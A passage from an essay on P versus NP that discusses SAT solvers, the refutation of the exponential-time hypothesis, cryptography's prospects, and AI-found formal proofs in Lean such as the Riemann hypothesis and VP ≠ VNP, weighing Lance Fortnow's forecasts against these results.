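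Size clearly isn't the explanation. Many competition formulas have millions of variables, but a commenter on the 2021 announcement in Computational Complexity pointed to a formula with fewer than 10,000 whose solution would break 128-bit AES, the standard secret-key cipher. Another commenter noted that such formulas have very few solutions and that changing one variable tends to affect all the rest. This is plausible, but it doesn't let us predict how long a solver will take on a new formula.

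Some SAT problems are hard even though nobody designed them to be. They are exceptions to a suggestion Fortnow heard from SAT researchers at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard. One, mentioned by a commenter, is colouring the squares of a grid so that no rectangle has four corners of the same colour. The formulas are small, but some are far beyond what solvers can handle. CDCL solvers also get stuck on unsatisfiable random formulas with three variables in each clause and about 4.27 clauses per variable, once these have around a thousand variables.

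Commenters on the 2024 post raised a more serious objection, that "practical" may partly mean "whatever solvers can do". People who write solvers ignore small handmade formulas that defeat their solvers, because industry doesn't use those formulas. People who translate industrial problems into SAT learn to avoid the patterns that solvers handle badly. One commenter compared this to an archer working with the person who positions the target. Another said that solvers often fail in practice but that hardly anyone publishes the failures.

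In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that "unless you go looking for hard problems, you'll rarely hit one you can't solve". That may well be true of the problems most programmers meet, but it's an impression, and he could have the same impression if failures were common but unreported. He was more cautious in 2024, when he asked how to capture practical problems mathematically and admitted, "I don't even know the right questions." Without a mathematical description of those problems, we can collect successes but can't test the general claim.

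### The exponential-time hypothesis

In October 2026 SAT turned out to be easier than researchers had believed, at least in theory. The result concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete version in which each clause has three literals (variables or their negations). Trying every assignment to n variables takes 2^n steps, while a 1985 algorithm needs only about 1.618^n (John D. Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Later algorithms lowered the base further, but in 1999 Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that it couldn't keep falling towards 1. Their exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) states that for some c > 0 every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). This is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time of 2^√n.

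OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted ETH, with a version of the proof that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The algorithm works for any fixed number of literals per clause and even counts the solutions. Since log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. A day later came Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with another refutation found by an internal Claude model.

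The fraction tends to zero extremely slowly. If the constant hidden by the O were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would still be about 0.97n for a million variables. It would fall to n/2 only when n reached 2^256, or about 10^77, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The actual algorithm is much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before the algorithm improves on exhaustive search. The version that achieves the stated running time offers no improvement on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the paper's main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to help.

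The result also doesn't speed up every NP problem. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best general algorithms take about 2^n steps for n cities. Translating the problem into 3-SAT uses too many variables. If the translation needs n^2 variables, for example, even a large saving in the exponent leaves a running time worse than 2^n. For the Facebook problem, ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than trying all the groups as the group size grows. Refuting ETH removes that reason to expect a limit, but it doesn't provide a faster algorithm.

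Fortnow told people who hoped that some version of the algorithm would help in practice, "It will never beat CDCL." Szeider's calculation makes this certain for the published algorithm, but "never" is a bold prediction about algorithms that build on it. The first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, published in 1979, was also useless in practice. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a different one, and its successors now beat the simplex method on many large problems. Still, the ETH algorithm is much further from being practical than the 1979 algorithm was, and CDCL benefits from regularities in industrial formulas that a worst-case method doesn't exploit.

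### Does cryptography still stand?

Nobody has proved that secure cryptography is possible. Quanta Magazine notes that such cryptography requires one-way functions, and proving that they exist would prove P ≠ NP. We trust ciphers largely because able people have tried to break them and failed. ETH had similar evidence for 27 years.

The refutation means that no function whose circuit grows only in proportion to its input can be exponentially hard to invert, because inverting it becomes a 3-SAT problem with a proportional number of variables. But cryptography can manage with less than exponential hardness, and the new running time is still far above polynomial. Using the algorithm on the AES formula makes no sense, because it would search through assignments to thousands of variables when an attacker could simply try the 2^128 keys.

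A mathematical discovery seems a more likely threat to cryptography than a faster general solver. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting messages against quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997, not a SAT solver. An AI system that is good at mathematics could find similar attacks without being able to solve NP-complete problems in general. We could therefore gain Optiland's ability to solve hard search problems but lose its secure cryptography, even if no theorem makes the two incompatible.

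Fortnow's evidence that cryptography has survived is fairly informal. In 2020 he observed that many attacks on computer systems occurred but that they rarely broke the cryptography. In November 2026 he asked what we could do with P = NP, "outside of breaking codes", that we couldn't already do by other means. He was assuming that we still can't break codes in general, but we can't tell from his question whether AI has weakened particular ciphers. The claim that cryptography is "unscathed" would need support from a survey of attacks.

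In December, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he would prefer a usable P = NP to Optiland. That preference is in tension with his November question, because if we are running out of things that only P = NP could do, we gain less by giving up cryptography for it. His aside that P = NP would spare us the worry about language models is also doubtful, because an algorithm that finds the smallest circuit to fit any data would also make powerful AI easier to build.

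Gasarch's worry about a transition period when codes would be broken is, if anything, too mild, because a fast enough algorithm would leave no secure public-key system to move to. Attackers could forge the digital signatures that protect software updates, and anyone who had stored old encrypted traffic could read it. Two people could still communicate secretly with a one-time pad, but they would first have to share a random key as long as all their messages combined.

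## Case three: finding mathematical proofs

Fortnow's 2009 survey also listed finding proofs by computer among the benefits of P = NP. This benefit follows more directly from P = NP than any other on his list, and it is where AI has surprised him most.

### Proof search as an NP problem

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise language. Each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and the last one is the theorem. A computer can check the list line by line, in time bounded by a fixed power of its length. Whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is therefore a question in NP, provided the time allowed may grow with n. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can answer it, and repeated questions then produce the proof one symbol at a time.

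The limit on length is essential because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof of any length. With the limit, a program can in principle try every string of n symbols, but there are far too many to try in practice. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^2000 strings of length 1,000.

In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, a letter written fifteen years before Cook's paper, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) asked how much better a machine could do. He let φ(n) be the number of steps the best machine needs to determine whether the hardest statement has a proof of n symbols. He thought φ(n) might well grow no faster than a constant times n or n^2. For 1,000 symbols, n^2 is only a million. If so, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. A mathematician would pick n so large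 that, if the machine found no proof, "there would be no point in thinking further about the problem".

Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that we can see the letter as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. But it had no influence on the field. According to Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*, von Neumann had cancer and died the next year without replying. The letter resurfaced only in 1988, according to Computational Complexity's *Kurt Gödel (1906-1978)* (2006).

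When the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, Fortnow and his colleagues joked that a proof of P = NP would be worth $7 million, because you could use it to solve the other six. That would work only if the proof gave an algorithm fast enough to use and the other problems had proofs of a manageable length. Someone would also have to state the problems formally, and Fortnow recalls that in 2000 there wasn't even a good way to formalize a proof.

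### The proofs of 2026

Lean has since provided one. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct. For years, large projects in Lean needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details. In his 2022 article, Fortnow hoped an AI system would one day do this work for his own papers.

By January 2025, Fortnow was a little more hopeful. In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he expected AI to verify well-written proofs in the "near future" by translating them into Lean. He thought AI had played only minor roles in developing new ideas for theorems, but expected it to "eventually" find critical steps in publishable theorems.

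Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium problem about whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, and formalized the whole proof in Lean. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) notes that Anthropic had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and "hardly caused a stir".

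On 6 October, OpenAI announced a large set of results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Fortnow (2026) counted 722 manuscripts settling 372 open problems in *Open No More*. He wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

One of AI's most important proofs is of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to a hard problem. Suppose we want to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard. So the proof shows that, unless P = NP, some NP problems are hard even to solve approximately.

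The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards this result for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She said that the proof centred on "a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was so badly written she could read it only with AI help.

The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried to prove it and obtained only a partial result. The night before the announcement, someone at a dinner suggested that a proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls answering that one could no longer be sure.

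Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, and he published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Finding it took months of expert guidance, but checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things that volunteers confirmed:

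- The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same output.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several checkers in different programming languages agreed, including two with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

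The first and third checks matter because a computer can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) worries about this more than about bugs in Lean.

The Riemann proof is longer than what Fortnow hoped for in 2009, when he had in mind proofs of under 100 pages. If a line of Lean averages 50 symbols, the proof has about 870 million symbols. An algorithm that took n^2 steps to find a proof of n symbols would need 24 years to find one this long on a computer running a billion steps a second, and an algorithm that took n^3 steps would need about 21 billion years. Even a fairly fast algorithm for NP problems might therefore not have found this proof, although it might have found a much shorter one if one exists.

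Fortnow admitted in November that he had "failed to imagine" AI finding proofs within five years of his article. In September he had noticed that a new result would answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details and writing up the argument would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude do it.

### Finding many proofs and finding every short one

In *Open No More*, Fortnow wrote that OpenAI's model had solved under 10% of the problems it attempted. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempts, so the rate was roughly 9.3%. That is a remarkable score, because these were research problems, many of which experts had failed to solve for decades. It also reflects only one model, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

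The rate doesn't measure the distance from P = NP well, because nobody knows how many of the other 3,600 or so problems have short proofs. For each problem and any practical length, a fast algorithm for NP would either produce a proof within that length or report that none exists. We could also run it on the opposite statement, in case the conjecture was false. When an AI model fails, we learn very little, since a two-page proof might still exist.

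An efficient program that found every short proof would also break ciphers. If some key beginning with 0 turns a known message into its encrypted form, that fact has a short proof, so the program could be used to find the key one bit at a time. Ciphers are secure in Optiland, so no efficient program there can find every short proof, just as none can learn every small circuit.

This leaves open how many of the theorems mathematicians care about are within reach. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* sets out an argument that AI will not make it easy to settle important open questions, because deciding what is provable has high computational complexity, and such problems are inherently hard in the general case on any computer we can build. The premises are reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them, because mathematicians don't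 work on the general case. They choose problems with a great deal of structure and a long literature, and an AI system can learn from both.

### Why Fortnow thinks P versus NP is different

In June 2026 Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity that nobody would settle P versus NP in his lifetime, even if people and AI worked together. His main argument was that a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that don't seem to search for anything. One example, which came from Gasarch, represents the friendships on Facebook as a table of zeros and ones and calculates its eigenvalues, a list of numbers that summarize the table. It answers yes if two eigenvalues, in positions given by prime numbers, differ by more than a certain amount. This obviously doesn't find groups of friends, but a proof must exclude it and infinitely many other strange procedures.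 In December he added neural networks, since a proof would have to show that every possible choice of weights fails.

A commenter replied that proving the halting problem undecidable also requires ruling out every algorithm, yet the proof is short. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program eventually stops. We write a new program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H outputs "stops" and stops otherwise. H is wrong about this program, and the same argument works for any H.

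Another commenter answered that algorithms with a time limit are much harder to rule out. That is true for P versus NP, but not because of the time limit alone. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used the same trick in 1965 to show that some problems have algorithms that take about n^5 steps but none that takes n^2. P versus NP is harder because a program built to contradict every polynomial-time algorithm has to simulate them all, and nobody knows how to turn the program's task into a problem in NP.

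A theorem also shows why simulation alone cannot settle whether P equals NP. Arguments that only simulate other programs still hold when every program gets free answers to some fixed set of questions. But theorists know one set of answers that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. Fortnow says that other approaches, such as studying circuits or using algebraic geometry, have stalled far below the full power of polynomial time. The halting problem therefore refutes his point about infinitely many algorithms, but not his point about missing techniques.

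In November Fortnow wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques "that AI won't come up with on its own", immediately after saying that he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. It is hard to hold both positions. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, describes a result that counts against the claim about techniques. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using an arrangement of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five, he assumed that the model had searched for a larger arrangement.

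The model proved that any valid colouring with five colours would yield a more regular kind, called weakly measurable, and then that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but nobody had used them to prove something about all colourings. Gasarch calls this a clear case where searching had reached its limits and OpenAI found a new approach. A week later he wrote that current language models probably can't produce new ideas, and that AI is combining known ones. Perhaps the distinction between new ideas and combinations of known ones isn't very sharp. A commenter on the June post suggested that the shortest proof of P ≠ NP might combine ideas from three or four distant fields that no single person has mastered.

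### VP ≠ VNP

The best test so far came on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, checked in Lean. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in the 1970s. Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) calls the proof the year's most important result in computational complexity.

The determinant and the permanent are two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both are calculated by choosing one entry from each row and column in every possible way, multiplying the entries in each choice, and combining the products. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them and adds the rest.

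The subtractions make it possible to compute the determinant in about n^3 steps, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n. The permanent is also far more useful for counting. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job. Valiant proved that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

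An algebraic circuit starts from variables and constants and can only add and multiply. VP is roughly the class of formulas that such circuits can compute with polynomially many operations. The determinant is in VP. The permanent is in the larger class VNP, and it is one of the hardest members, so the two classes differ if the permanent has no small circuit. Anthropic's proof shows that it needs at least

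2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

operations, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, this equals n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3). The power is 2 for n = 256 and reaches 3 only when n is about 134 million, but it keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports.

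Researchers had developed an ambitious programme based on algebraic geometry to prove results like this, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none of it. The proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's idea to split the problem into two cases. It handles one with matrix rank and the other with diagonalization, the method used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable.

Fortnow gives two reasons why proving VP ≠ VNP wouldn't prove P ≠ NP. First, the corresponding statement about ordinary circuits, which work on bits, is weaker than the claim that NP problems have no small circuits. Second, VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even this weaker statement, because algebraic circuits may be much less powerful than ordinary ones.

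His example is the problem of telling whether a circuit ever gives an output other than zero. For an algebraic circuit, we can test this with random numbers. If the formula has degree 100 and isn't always zero, random whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 will give zero at most 1% of the time, so a few trials are enough. For ordinary circuits, even very simple ones, the same question is SAT. A method that works against algebraic circuits may therefore fail against programs that can manipulate individual bits.

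This is a good reason to think that proving P ≠ NP needs more. But it also means that AI has now ruled out every small circuit of a very general kind, which theorists had tried to do for more than forty years. A day later, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices can use fundamentally fewer than n^2.25 arithmetic operations. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any such bound above n^2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

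### Formalizing complexity theory

In his June post, Fortnow also argued that complexity theory is very messy to formalize. He couldn't get an AI system to give him a full Lean proof that P is closed under complement (a problem stays in P if we swap its yes and no answers), which is trivial to prove on paper.

Fortnow explained the difficulty on 15 October in *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His example was a well-known theorem about randomized algorithms whose proof comes down to a single formula. Claude could formalize the probability argument without too much trouble. The hard part was proving that a computer can evaluate the formula's simple operations on bits in polynomial time, a fact so obvious that Fortnow hadn't mentioned it when he presented the proof in 2025. Lean requires a fully detailed proof of this for a precisely defined machine.

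Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of L = RL = BPL, a theorem that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. He added an update: "so maybe ignore this whole post?" A commenter pointed him to *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Gnatenko, 2026), which avoids much of the trouble by defining complexity classes through logical formulas instead of machines. Gnatenko's library contains 73 proofs that problems are complete for their class, covering 14 classes. Fortnow's December post repeats his other arguments about P versus NP but not the one in this post.

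### How well his forecasts have done

The formalization argument is the third of Fortnow's expectations to fail, and in all three he underestimated AI. The first was the article's judgement that filling in and verifying his proofs was a long way off. The second came in June 2026, when he wrote of a "huge chasm" between the Erdős-style combinatorial problems AI had solved and the Millennium problems. OpenAI crossed it three months later.

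Other experts' forecasts have been no better. Gasarch thought in January 2026 that the Unique Games Conjecture would take another 10 to 20 years. Forecasts about P versus NP have also failed, by being too hopeful. In 1975 Michael Sipser, then a graduate student, bet Leonard Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would solve it by the end of the century, and he had to pay.

In December Fortnow compared pointing language models at P versus NP to getting many cavemen to work together to reach the moon, because there is too much to do on the way. Patrick, a commenter on the blog Computational Complexity, objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months or even days, in which case being sure that AI will fail is like being sure that people would fail given hundreds of years. He mentioned the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is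 denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Ruling out every possible arrangement must once have seemed hopeless, but Thomas Hales did it in 1998, nearly four centuries after Kepler, with techniques that didn't exist in Kepler's time.

Patrick's argument depends on AI being able to build up new theory over a long period, as generations of mathematicians do, and so far there is little evidence that it can. The Riemann proof is the best example, but an expert guided the work for months. Still, Fortnow's prediction covers his whole lifetime, which could easily include another two or three decades of progress in AI. The lack of any workable approach is a good reason not to expect a proof next year, but a much weaker reason to rule one out by 2050.
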